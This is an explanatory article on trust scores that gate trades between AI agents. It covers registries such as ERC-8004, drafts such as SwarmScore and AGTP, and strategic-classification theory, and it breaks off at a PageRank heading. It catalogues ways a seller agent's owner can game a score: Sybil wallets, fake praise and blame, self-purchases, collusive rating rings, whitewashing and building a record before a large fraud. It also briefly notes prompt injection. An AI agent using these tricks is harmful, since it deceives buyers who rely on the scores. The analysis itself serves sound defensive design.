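# Strategic manipulation of trust scores in markets of AI agents

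## What a trust score is and how it gates a trade between AI agents

A trust score is a number that summarises how reliably a counterparty, the other side of a trade, is likely to behave. Lenders have scored people this way for decades, and online marketplaces have scored sellers. Trust scores are now spreading to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that buy, sell or delegate tasks without a person approving each step. These agents increasingly deal with sellers they have never met, and many designs let a trade go ahead only if the seller's score reaches a threshold, the lowest score the buyer will accept. Sellers therefore have a reason to reach the threshold, whether by improvement, which means raising the quality the score stands for, or by gaming, which means raising the score without raising that quality.

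### One purchase

Suppose a shipping firm's agent needs to know how many vessels are waiting outside a port, and a seller it doesn't know offers the count for five cents. How would the agent find that seller and decide whether to trust it?

In August 2025, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a set of public registries on the Ethereum blockchain for agents with no prior dealings. Its contracts have run on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity registry that gives each agent a number and a link to a file listing its services, and a reputation registry that collects feedback records, each containing one reviewer address's rating of one agent. The design also includes a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues saw no main-network deployment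 of it by mid-May 2026, and Singh (2026), in a developer guide from September, still did not count it among the official main-network contracts.

The buying agent finds the port-data seller in the identity registry, reads its feedback, and calculates a trust score of 93. This is above the agent's own threshold of 90, so the agent buys.

Payment runs over a separate protocol, x402, which lets software pay for a web service within the web request itself. According to documentation from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, the buyer first requests the data, and the server replies with a price, a recipient and the payment options it accepts. The buyer signs a payment and resends the request with the payment attached. The server asks a facilitator, a service that checks and executes payments, to verify the payment. Once it is verified, the server does the work, asks the facilitator to settle the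 payment, and returns the data after settlement is confirmed. The buyer can then file a feedback record containing a value, up to two tags naming what the value measures, and a link to a longer file. That file can include the x402 receipt, which is evidence that the reviewer at least paid for something.

None of the nine steps involves looking up a score. De Rossi and colleagues call payment layers "orthogonal" to their registries, and the optional receipt is the main link between the two. A score gates the trade only if the buyer's own software, or a marketplace acting for the buyer, checks it before the first request.

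### Why strangers need a signal

In the port example, the buyer signs the payment at step three and sees the data at step nine. The facilitator checks that the payment is good, but nobody checks the ship count. Economists call quality hidden when a buyer cannot fully assess a service before paying for it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) starts from this problem and argues that if future customers look at past behaviour, a good record brings in business, so the seller has something to lose by cheating. The problem is worse than usual with port data, because the buyer may not know even afterwards whether the count was right.

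Long-standing partners can rely on their memory of past trades, which strangers lack. Courts don't help either, because a claim over five cents costs far more than it could recover, and the buyer may not know the seller's name. Gatta and colleagues contrast this with centralised platforms, whose operators can suspend a seller, keep its history and require a verified payment method or business papers. An open registry has no such safeguards, so the score has to replace identity checks and the threat of exclusion.

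A single number also loses the distinction that Gatta and colleagues make in their model between the level of a reputation (how good the ratings are) and its maturity (how much evidence lies behind them). An average of 93 clears a threshold of 90 whether it comes from four ratings or four thousand, and a buyer who reads only the average will treat the two cases alike.

### Who computes the number

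It would be natural to assume that ERC-8004 stores a score for each agent. It doesn't. Xiong and colleagues explain that the contract keeps individual ratings and offers a function that averages whichever ones the caller selects:

S = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here the v's are the unrevoked ratings from the reviewers and tags the caller has chosen to count. Say three reviewers gave the port-data seller 100, 100 and 40. Two buyers with a threshold of 90 can both read the same registry correctly and still decide differently. One who accepts all three reviewers gets a score of 80 and declines the trade, while one who recognises only the first two gets 100 and pays.

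So a great deal depends on the choice of reviewers, and the registry does little to narrow it. The deployed contract rejects ratings from an agent's owner and authorised operators, but anyone else can rate the agent, even without having been a customer. An older draft on Ethereum's standards site required the seller to sign an authorisation for each reviewer and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither rule. Even with those rules, according to the draft, false identities could still inflate a reputation.

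Other parties can compute a score from the same public records. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)*, for instance, produces a score from 0 to 100. Feedback counts for 50 per cent, a measure of resistance to false identities for 20 per cent, and validation and reliability for 15 per cent each. If there is no validation registry, the formula redistributes validation's weight among the other components, which raises feedback's share to about 59 per cent. A platform can also score its sellers from its own transaction logs. Outsiders cannot write to these logs directly, but the buyer has to trust the platform.

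### Two proposed gates

Two designs, both described in Internet-Drafts, show how a score can control access. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Both drafts are individual proposals, not adopted standards.

*SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1000 based on an agent's last 90 days of activity. Up to 400 points come from browser tasks, and up to 600 from sales settled through AP2, a payment protocol for agents. Each part multiplies the success rate by a volume factor, which reaches its maximum at 100 browser tasks and 50 sales. An agent needs a score of 700 with at least 50 tasks and 25 sales for the "standard" tier, and 850 with at least 100 tasks and 50 sales for the "elite" tier. The marketplace holds back a share of each payment until delivery, and a higher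 score reduces that share. At 700, it holds about $440 of a $1,000 payment, and the agent gets the rest at once. That version of the draft expired in September 2026.

Below the volume caps, the number of attempts cancels out of the formula, leaving 4 points per successful task and 12 per successful sale. Failures in that range therefore do not lower the score, a consequence Stone does not discuss. An agent with 30 successful sales in 30 attempts earns the same 360 points as one with 30 in 50.

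Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, models trust scoring on credit bureaus. An issuer computes a score between 0.0 and 1.0 by any method it chooses, then signs and timestamps it. For a purchase, Hood recommends that the buyer accept no score more than 30 seconds old. Buyers choose their own thresholds. Common uses in the draft include accepting every request from agents above the threshold and sending the rest to a human, or refusing to delegate a task to an agent below it. The signature and timestamp protect against forged and stale scores, but not against a genuine, recent score based on manipulated evidence. For that problem, Hood mostly offers advice to issuers, such as giving no weight to what agents attest about themselves.

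*ERC-8259*, another Ethereum draft, has the bluntest gate. A contract allows an action if the agent's score is above 700, restricts it if the score is from 300 to 700, and refuses it if the score is below 300. A separate threat rating can also block an agent.

### Why the line matters

Under Stone's formula, a seller with 50 successful browser tasks and 41 successful sales has 200 + 492 = 692 points and is in the bottom tier. One more sale adds 12 points, which brings the score to 704 and moves the seller into the standard tier. The eleventh sale also added 12 points but did not change the tier. The payment holdback falls gradually, and the 42nd sale lowers it from about 44.6 per cent to 43.7 per cent.

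With any hard threshold, a small rise in score makes no difference to a seller far below or comfortably above the line, but it gives a seller just short of the line every trade it would otherwise lose. Manipulation should therefore be concentrated near the threshold. In Stone's scheme it need not take much effort, because the formula counts sales and ignores their price. The owner could buy from itself through a second account for a few cents plus the platform's fee. Stone lists both "volume farming" through low-value transactions and the use of controlled buyer accounts as attacks, but the section the draft cites for a full treatment contains only one line, about an unrelated registration formality.

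On the live ERC-8004 registry, an agent can need even less additional feedback to pass a trust threshold. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' payments, cites Xiong and colleagues' finding that one top-valued record lifts the median rated agent past a threshold of 90.

### The basic manipulations

Most of the tricks are older than AI agents. The port-data seller can illustrate all of them.

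- False praise: good ratings that the service did not earn. Three friends of the seller's owner each post a 100 without buying anything.
- False blame: bad ratings aimed at a competitor. A rival data seller posts a string of zeros and the average drops from 93 to 70.
- Sybil identities: many false identities run by the same party. The owner opens two hundred wallet addresses and files one rating from each, so that one person looks like a crowd of customers.
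- Collusive endorsement: ratings, links or payments exchanged among allied or commonly owned agents. Five sellers buy a five-cent report from one another every morning and rate it highly. The payments are real, so asking for receipts does not catch them.
- Building a record on small jobs to cheat on a large one. The seller delivers five hundred honest counts at five cents each, takes $4,000 in advance for a year of forecasts, and disappears.
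- Whitewashing: abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.

Sybil identities are mainly a tool for posting fake praise and blame. The ease of creating new identities also makes whitewashing possible. The fifth trick differs from the others because every rating in the seller's record was true when the reviewer wrote it, so no filter for fake feedback would have caught it.

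Whitewashing, in which an agent sheds a bad score by returning under a new name, depends heavily on how a scheme treats newcomers. In the June 2026 version of the AGTP draft, Hood advised issuers to start new agents between 0.40 and 0.60 because nothing was yet known about them. An agent whose conduct had lowered its score to 0.30 would therefore gain by whitewashing. The deterrents are the trouble of registering again, which in Hood's top tier can mean proving control of an internet domain, and the loss of whatever the old name was still worth.

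### Other grounds for trust

A buyer doesn't have to rely on ratings. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six grounds on which one agent might trust another. The examples here again use the port-data seller.

| Ground | What the buyer relies on | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential (Hu and Rong call it a "brief") | A signed statement, usually from a third party | The port authority certifies the seller as a data reseller | Depends on the issuer and can go out of date |
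| Claim | The seller's own description | The seller's file promises accuracy to one vessel | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the software did | A signed log shows that the program read the port's feed | Costly, and the task must be one that a machine can check |
| Stake | A deposit that the seller forfeits after proven misconduct | The seller puts up $50 against false counts | Someone has to establish the fault |
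| Reputation | Ratings from past customers | An average of 93 | Lags behind conduct and invites all the tricks above |
| Constraint | Limits on what either agent can do | The buyer's wallet cannot spend more than a dollar a day | Caps the damage but does not measure reliability |

Hu and Rong advise treating reputation as a layered signal and "never a single gate". They say a score may help to rank sellers or decide how often to check their work, but should not replace proof for high-stakes actions. This is a design judgment based on the structure of the protocols and earlier research; they did not run a market or mount an attack. They also warn that an agent built on a language model may have an excellent record and still behave badly on its next job because of a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the text it reads. Under ERC-8004, the record may not even describe the current owner's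 conduct. Each identity is a transferable token, and the registry files feedback under the agent's number, so whoever buys the token takes over the ratings too.

Score gates keep appearing in the drafts because ratings may be the only basis for deciding whether to buy a cheap service whose quality is a matter of opinion. Proof works better for checking a calculation than for judging whether a summary was good, and a deposit needs a referee, who would cost more than a five-cent service. Even so, the designers seem uneasy about relying on ratings. Stone encourages operators to use SwarmScore as one signal among several, and Hood treats the score as one input to a buyer's decision.

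### Do agents actually check?

There is little evidence on how often deployed agents consult a score before paying. The closest study covers feedback rather than score checks. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on Ethereum's research forum, examined the registry on the main network from 29 January to 9 June 2026. About 95 per cent of registered agents had no recorded client and another 4 per cent had exactly one, so nearly all of them had little or no score to consult. Feedback came mostly from ordinary wallet addresses, and agents rarely rated other agents.

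Commenters on the post suspected that much of the activity happens off the blockchain, and OB-David agreed that Ethereum's main network, where transactions are expensive, may not be the most representative place to look. That seems right, since by mid-May Xiong and colleagues had counted 122,798 feedback records on Base, a cheaper network, compared with 3,058 on Ethereum.

Even a complete set of feedback would not show how many buyers use trust scores, because reading a score normally leaves no trace. A buyer can call the function that returns the average without making a transaction or changing anything on the blockchain. An agent that checks every seller can therefore look identical in the public record to one that checks none. Hu and Rong note that the benefits of ERC-8004 are optional unless counterparties demand validation or a minimum reputation. Figures on how many do would have to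 come from buyers' own logs or from marketplaces that apply a threshold for them.

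## Theory: how agents respond to a known threshold

The public record doesn't show which buyers check scores, but a seller that knows the threshold can still work out what passing it is worth and what it would cost. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their features (the measured attributes the rule uses) to get a better decision. Its standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015).

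Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might sensibly count books. Once parents learn of this, they can fill an attic with books nobody reads, and the count stops being useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure is no longer a good one when people aim at it.

Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game with three steps.

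1. The scorer publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects each subject.
2. Each subject sees the rule and may change its features from x to y, at a cost c(x, y).
3. The scorer applies the rule to the changed features. The decision is correct if it matches the subject's original quality.

If passing is worth V, a subject picks the y that maximises

V · f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. So the subject looks for the cheapest y that passes and moves there only if it costs less than V. A subject that passes already stays put, as does one for whom passing is too expensive. The scorer can work all this out beforehand, and picks the rule that will make the fewest mistakes after everyone has moved. Economists call a game in which one side commits first a Stackelberg game.

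### A worked example

Suppose the true quality of port-data sellers runs evenly from 0 to 100, and a buyer wants only those at 70 or above. Without gaming, a seller's score equals its quality. Passing is worth $10 to a seller, about what it would take in from 200 five-cent sales, and each point of score costs $0.50 to fake. A seller will therefore fake up to 20 points. (At exactly 20 points it breaks even. The example assumes that it goes ahead. Hardt and colleagues assume that it doesn't, which matters only for sellers exactly on the edge.)

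If the buyer wants sellers with a quality of at least 70 and publishes a threshold of 70, it will accept everyone from 50 up, since a seller at 50 can spend $10 to show a 70. If it publishes 90 instead, the weakest seller who can afford to pass has a quality of 70, so the buyer gets exactly the sellers it wanted.

| Published threshold | Lowest quality that passes | Wrong decisions | Average cost of passing for a good seller |
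|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 20% | $0 |
| 80 | 60 | 10% | $0.83 |
| 90 | 70 | 0% | $3.33 |
| 100 | 80 | 10% | $7.50 |

Goodhart's law is therefore a matter of degree. At a threshold of 90, every seller between 70 and 90 games the score and the buyer still makes no mistakes. But all of those sellers now show exactly 90, so the buyer can't rank them. A seller that shows 93 is probably genuine, at least if every buyer uses the same threshold, because one that was faking would have stopped at 90. A 93 is therefore more reassuring than a three-point lead would normally be.

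The buyer's calculation is easy with one feature. For many features, Hardt and colleagues showed how to learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently when costs are separable, meaning roughly that each set of features has its own cost however the subject got there. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change would improve, is hard to find under a similar assumption.

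Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They used real reviews but simulated the spammers' reactions, based on a rough estimate of the revenue a spammer loses by changing each attribute of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of sending the message. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when the cost estimate was well off and the spammers gamed only a little. This is some evidence that a scorer doesn't need to know costs precisely, though the simulated spammers behaved roughly as the theory assumes.

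### What good sellers pay

The last column of the table shows the social burden of each threshold. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines this as the least that each subject who deserves to pass would have to spend to do so, averaged over all such subjects. The average includes those who would give up because the price is too high, which is why it reaches $7.50 at a threshold of 100.

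They proved that raising the threshold never lowers the burden on good sellers. For a broad class of costs, they also proved that any gain in accuracy over the naive threshold (70 in the example) increases that burden. Accuracy rises until the threshold reaches 90 in the example, so raising it from 70 to 90 helps the buyer but hurts good sellers. Above 90, both accuracy and burden get worse, so nobody should want a threshold that high.

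Milli and colleagues note that earlier work had mostly studied the two ends of this range, and they argue that the right choice is usually somewhere between them. In the example, moving from 90 to 80 cuts the burden by three quarters, but the buyer then misjudges one seller in ten. That error rate may be acceptable for a five-cent ship count but not for a $4,000 contract.

This burden is troubling when the points come from fake ratings. A seller of quality 75 is good enough, but if the threshold is 90, it gets in only by acquiring 15 points it hasn't earned. Milli and colleagues mention a legal version in the United States, where creditworthy people open credit lines just to raise their credit scores. An owner who refuses to fake ratings acts like one for whom faking is infinitely expensive, so its seller is rejected at any quality below 90.

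### When faking costs more for some than for others

Suppose honest sellers pay $1 a point, because they have to persuade real customers to leave extra ratings, while an attacker with two hundred wallet addresses pays $0.25. Honest sellers can now afford 10 points and attackers 40. At a threshold of 90, honest sellers who start between 70 and 80 are good enough but lose their trades, while attackers who start at 50 or above can reach the threshold.

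Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that a better threshold can't fix this when a scorer must apply the same rule to two groups with different costs. In the example, a threshold of 80 would sort the honest sellers perfectly, but sorting the attackers perfectly would take a threshold of 110. No sensible buyer goes below 80 or above 110, and anywhere between the two, the only mistakes are accepting some bad sellers from the low-cost group and rejecting some good ones from the high-cost group.

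| Threshold | Attackers wrongly accepted | Honest sellers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Quality 40 to 70 | None |
| 90 | Quality 50 to 70 | Quality 70 to 80 |
| 100 | Quality 60 to 70 | Quality 70 to 90 |

The two ranges add up to 30 points in every row. If the groups are the same size and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, moving the threshold only changes who bears the mistakes, and the buyer has no reason to prefer one of these thresholds over another. Hu and colleagues prove this for costs that rise linearly.

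Hu and colleagues had university admissions in mind, where wealthy applicants can raise their scores most easily because they can pay for test preparation. In a market of agents, the sellers who can raise their scores most easily are those running the most Sybil identities. The errors then favour the sellers that the threshold is meant to keep out.

Hu and colleagues found that helping the high-cost group can backfire. Suppose the buyer particularly dislikes losing honest sellers and so uses a threshold of 80. If a platform then subsidises honest sellers, cutting their cost to $0.50 a point, the buyer can raise the threshold to 90 without losing any of them. An honest seller of quality 80, which used to pass without spending anything, now has to spend $5, and one of quality 70 still spends $10. No honest seller gains a trade, the attackers also do worse, and only the buyer is better off.

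### When points cost almost nothing

If faking one point costs k, the threshold that sorts sellers correctly is 70 + V/k. With V at $10, the threshold is 90 when a point costs $0.50 and 95 when it costs $0.40. It reaches 100, the maximum score, at about $0.33, and below that cost no threshold sorts sellers correctly. At $0.25, a buyer that requires a perfect score still accepts sellers of quality 60 and up. At $0.10, a seller of quality 0 can fake all 100 points. Every seller can then reach any threshold, so the score carries no information and the buyer can only accept everyone or no one.

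How well a threshold resists manipulation depends on V/k, the value of passing divided by the price of a fake point. A score that works for small purchases can fail for large ones, because passing is worth more. It can also fail as more buyers rely on the same threshold, since each one raises V without changing k. On the ERC-8004 registry, k may already be very low, because Xiong and colleagues found that a single top-valued record lifts the median rated agent's score past 90.

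### Gaming and improvement

The discussion so far has treated any change of features as faking, but the port-data seller could also raise its ratings by fixing its ship counts, which would benefit the buyer. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a scorer that sees only the features, and not the effort behind them, can get subjects to choose improvement over gaming.

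The main example is a student with a fixed amount of effort to divide. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If the grade depends on the test alone, the student cheats, because cheating adds 3 points and studying adds 2. If the test and homework count equally, the student studies, because studying adds 2 points to the average and either kind of cheating adds 1.5. When returns are constant, as they are here, studying is the best choice as long as each mark carries between a third and two thirds of the weight.

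For this example, the condition under which some weighting makes studying pay is:

(study's effect on test ÷ cheating's effect) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect) ≥ 1

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3. If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points, the sum would be 4/5 and no weighting would work, because the student could match an hour of study with 48 minutes of cheating and copying.

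Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general result with the same logic. If less than one unit of other kinds of effort could raise every feature by at least as much as one unit of the effort the scorer wants, no rule that rewards higher features can elicit the wanted effort. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features can elicit it, so a more complicated rule never succeeds where every weighted sum fails.

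They apply this to a restaurant on a review site. The owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both reviews and visitors, so the site should give weight to both. This advice works poorly for agents, because a Sybil customer can raise both features at once by making a purchase and leaving a rating. If an hour of running such accounts adds 3 to each feature and an hour of real improvement adds 2, then 40 minutes of faking matches an hour of improvement, and balancing the weights doesn't help. The scorer needs features that a single fake cannot raise together.

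The table below applies this reasoning to features that a trust score for agents might use. The last column is a judgement based on how easy each trick looks, not on measurements.

| Feature | Cheapest way to raise it without a better service | What it probably rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successful sales | Buy from oneself for a few cents | Gaming |
| Average rating from any address | Post ratings from one's own wallets | Gaming |
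| The seller's own description | Rewrite it | Gaming |
| Age of the identity | Wait | Neither |
| Repeat purchases by customers the buyer already knows | Bribe those customers | Improvement |
| Results of surprise test purchases | Spot the tester and treat it well | Improvement, if testers look like ordinary customers |

Scoring agents by age seems attractive because age is hard to fake, but Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that a rule nobody can influence gives nobody a reason to improve.

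Kleinberg and Raghavan's subjects always want a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers subjects who want only a reasonably high probability of passing a threshold, and who therefore have no reason to keep improving once they are safely past it.

### Keeping the threshold secret

Publishing the threshold tells sellers where to aim, so secrecy is appealing, and credit bureaus rely on it. Hardt and colleagues argued that secrecy "is not a robust solution", since information leaks and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit data to reverse-engineer the formula of SCHUFA, the national credit bureau. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

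Secrecy also causes problems before the rule fully leaks, because subjects who only partly know it respond in ways the scorer didn't plan for. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the scorer's error rate when subjects have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it.

In the earlier example, faking costs sellers $0.50 a point and a threshold of 90 sorts everyone correctly. Now the buyer hides the threshold, and sellers guess 85. Those between 70 and 85 fake their scores up to 85 and fail. Those between 85 and 90 do nothing because they think they are safe, and they fail too. With a guess that is off by only five points, the buyer loses every seller between 70 and 90, a fifth of the market and two thirds of the good sellers. If sellers guess 95, the damage is smaller. Those from 75 up pass, some after paying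 for points they didn't need, and only those between 70 and 75 give up. Small errors can have large effects because sellers cluster at the score they believe is the threshold.

Ghalme and colleagues measured the effect on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. They simulated how applicants would respond if each learned the rule from a sample of past decisions. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, the lender turned away roughly half of the deserving applicants it would have accepted under an open rule. One applicant would have got the loan on her true features, but nearly all her contacts on the site had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan.

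Keeping the rule secret can also reduce the scorer's errors. Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which subjects' misunderstandings of the rule corrected the scorer's mistakes, and even cases in which a secret rule beat the best possible open one. But the theory suggests that a scorer who keeps the rule secret shouldn't assume that subjects respond as if they knew it.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a scorer that changes its rule over time. Subjects know only past rules, as university applicants might know last year's cutoff, and respond to a weighted average of them in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. Hiding the current rule can multiply the scorer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases the multiplier is the number of different starting points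 from which subjects can reach the same features. Both are worst-case results for scorers that don't randomise, and the increase might be smaller in a typical market.

As a compromise, a buyer can disclose a range that contains its threshold. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the scorer announces a set of possible rules and privately chooses one. The agents being scored are cautious and move only if they can satisfy every rule in the set. If the buyer says its threshold lies between 80 and 95, a cautious seller aims for 95. Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that hiding a threshold within a range works like a higher cost of moving, so it discourages some gaming but cannot raise the best attainable accuracy.

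Ambiguity about which features will count is more useful. In a test on artificial data, an ordinary rule that ignored gaming got 62.9 per cent of decisions right, and a single published rule that anticipated gaming got 88.4 per cent. Announcing two possible rules raised this to 94.5 per cent, and announcing three raised it to 99.2. More ambiguity isn't always better, though. In another test, the social burden fell at first as the number of possible rules grew, then rose again. Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of the student shows why this uncertainty might also encourage improvement. If only one of two marks will count and a cautious student doesn't know which, they will want to raise the lower one, and studying does that better than any mixture of cheating and copying.

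But the owner of a swarm of agents has good reason to gamble if it can easily discard a failed identity. Such an owner is more like the subjects in Cohen and colleagues (2024), *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, who weigh the possible rules by probability and maximise their expected gain. An owner could also run several sellers with different scores and watch which of them get orders. In a simulation, *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) found that subjects who pooled their observations needed to see no more than 100 decisions to erase the advantage of a fixed secret rule. Agents that share logs could presumably do this quickly. In a market of agents, then, a fixed secret threshold looks like a short-lived defence, with substantial drawbacks while sellers are still guessing.

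### Adding chance

A scoring rule chosen at random is harder to reverse-engineer than a fixed one, because agents can know the odds exactly and still not know which rule they will face. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020), an early paper making the case for randomizing, showed that randomness can improve the scorer's accuracy when the score is one-dimensional.

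For example, in the market where everyone fakes points at $0.25 each, the best fixed threshold is 100, which lets in bad sellers between 60 and 70, who make up 10 per cent of the market. If the buyer instead accepts a score of 100 only three times out of four, faking a 100 is worth $7.50 on average. That pays for 30 points instead of 40, so no seller below 70 fakes a 100. The buyer now turns away a quarter of the good sellers, or 7.5 per cent of the market, so its total error falls from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

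If a buyer randomly refuses some sellers that meet the threshold, meeting it is worth less, which discourages faking just as making scores harder to fake would. But a seller whose software can keep asking until it is accepted will get through almost every time, so the buyer has to make each refusal last. The buyer also has to accept turning away some sellers that it believes are good.

### When the scorer keeps updating

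So far, the scorer has chosen its rule in advance. In practice, scorers refit their rules to new data, which reflects how people reacted to the old rule. In performative prediction, acting on a forecast changes the outcome being forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of it that includes strategic classification as a special case.

Perdomo and colleagues open with the example of a bank that charges more when it expects more defaults. Suppose 4 per cent of a group of borrowers would default on a cheap loan, and each percentage point in the bank's forecast pushes another half a point of the group into default by raising the interest rate. If the bank forecasts 4 per cent, defaults rise to 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 per cent. The bank refits its model and forecasts 6, which leads to 7, then 7.5, and so on towards 8. A forecast of 8 produces a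 default rate of 8, so refitting no longer changes anything. They call this a performatively stable point.

Each refit halves the remaining distance to 8 because each forecast point adds half a point of default. If each point added a full point, the forecasts would run 4, 8, 12, 16 and never settle. With more than a full point, they would climb ever faster until they hit 100 per cent. Measuring how strong this feedback is in real lending requires loan records.

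Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity, meaning how far the outcomes shift when the model changes by one unit. γ and β describe the loss function, the formula that penalises wrong forecasts. γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. The two are equal for the squared error of the bank's forecast, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the example, ε is 0.5.

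Refitting quickly reaches a single stable point if the condition holds, and may or may not converge if it fails. For example, a reaction that spread outcomes more widely without moving their average would not affect a forecast of the average.

A stable forecast has the lowest error given the outcomes it produces, but a different forecast might produce outcomes that allow a lower error. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the bank's stable forecast of 8 per cent has an average squared error of 0.0736. If the bank forecast 0 and lent cheaply to everyone, 4 per cent would default, and the average squared error would be 0.04. The forecast of 0 is wrong, but its error is lower because fewer borrowers default. Perdomo and colleagues call the forecast with the lowest error, after allowing for its own effects, performatively optimal. They proved that the stable and optimal forecasts are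 close together when the loss function is well behaved and the feedback is weak.

The seller example has the same gap. A buyer that starts with a threshold of 70 and simply refits will notice that the sellers showing exactly 70 are bad, and move the threshold just above them. Sellers raise their scores to match, and the buyer moves the threshold again, until it reaches 80. The sellers showing exactly 80 then have true qualities between 60 and 80, and half of them are good, so moving the threshold past them would exclude as many good sellers as bad ones. The buyer stops there, wrong about one seller in ten. It would make no mistakes with a threshold of 90, but to find that threshold it has to anticipate how sellers will respond, as Hardt and colleagues' scorer does. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because a hard pass-or-fail threshold isn't smooth enough.

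Feedback can also make forecasts swing back and forth. Suppose a seller fails on 10 per cent of orders when buyers expect no failures, but tries harder as they grow suspicious, cutting its failure rate by one point for each point they add to their forecast. If buyers always forecast the last round's failure rate, their forecasts alternate between 0 and 10 per cent for ever. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that refitting on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems. If the buyers average the last two rounds, their forecasts run 0, 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25 and approach 5. Averaging can't help the runaway bank, which has no stable point.

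### Language models as the subjects

All of these results assume subjects that calculate well. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) is the closest test of whether language models respond this way. It used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as advisers to simulated people. In each of five settings, 1,000 applicants with different profiles asked a model how to divide their effort among features such as education or debt. The models did not see the decision rule. The researchers compared the advice with the response that the theory predicts for someone who knows the rule approximately. They measured both the gain in score and the real improvement, which counts only changes to features that affect the true outcome.

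The results for GPT-5 below are on a scale from 0 to 1. They come from the version of the experiment in which the scorer's rule is the same formula as the true measure of quality.

| Setting | Score gain, theory | Score gain, GPT-5 | Real improvement, theory | Real improvement, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.312 | 0.269 | 0.308 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
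| Law school | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.002 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.170 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory reasonably approximates how people behave when they follow a model's advice. That seems fair for hiring and law school, but clearly not for loans. There, the best response was mostly to take out more property loans and to report a slightly lower income, which raised the score by 0.095 but did almost nothing for the applicant's real ability to repay. GPT-5 gave the sensible advice to reduce debt and earn more, which barely changed the score.

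In a second version, which used a more complex model as the true measure of quality, GPT-5's loan advice produced a real improvement of 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response. The lender's rule hardly rewarded this improvement, which is the failure that Kleinberg and Raghavan's work is meant to prevent. The loan case also complicates the argument about secrecy, because hiding the rule made little difference in hiring or law school, where common sense is a good guide, but a great deal of difference in lending, where the rule was peculiar.

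In the public assistance row, "real improvement" can mean becoming poorer. Income affects eligibility, so it counts as a feature that changes the true outcome, and applicants became more eligible by lowering their income, as the models advised.

The experiment differs from a market of agents because the models advised people and did not trade, and they had no profits or identities of their own to lose. They also had no published threshold to aim for, so the experiment doesn't test the central prediction that subjects will cluster just above it. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may calculate better.

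Language-model agents may also fall further short of the theory when the threshold is hidden than when it is published. In simulations of business decisions, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found language models more reliable in roles that called for a direct response to payoffs than in roles that required interpreting signals from other agents. Sellers can respond directly to payoffs when the threshold is published and the price per point is known, but they have to infer a hidden threshold from other sellers' successes and failures.

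## Theory: endorsement graphs, link farms and collusion

The examples so far took k, the price of a fake point, as given. When scores are based on who endorses whom, anyone who knows the formula can calculate k. These scores treat a market as a graph in which each agent is a node and each endorsement is an arrow from one agent to another. An agent's score depends on the scores of the agents that endorse it.

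Graph scores are attractive because they should give little weight to praise from unknown parties. A plain average counts a rating from a wallet opened this morning as much as one from a customer of many years. A graph score should give the new wallet's rating almost no weight, because nobody has endorsed that wallet. How well a score does this depends mostly on where the trust in the graph starts.

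### PageRank

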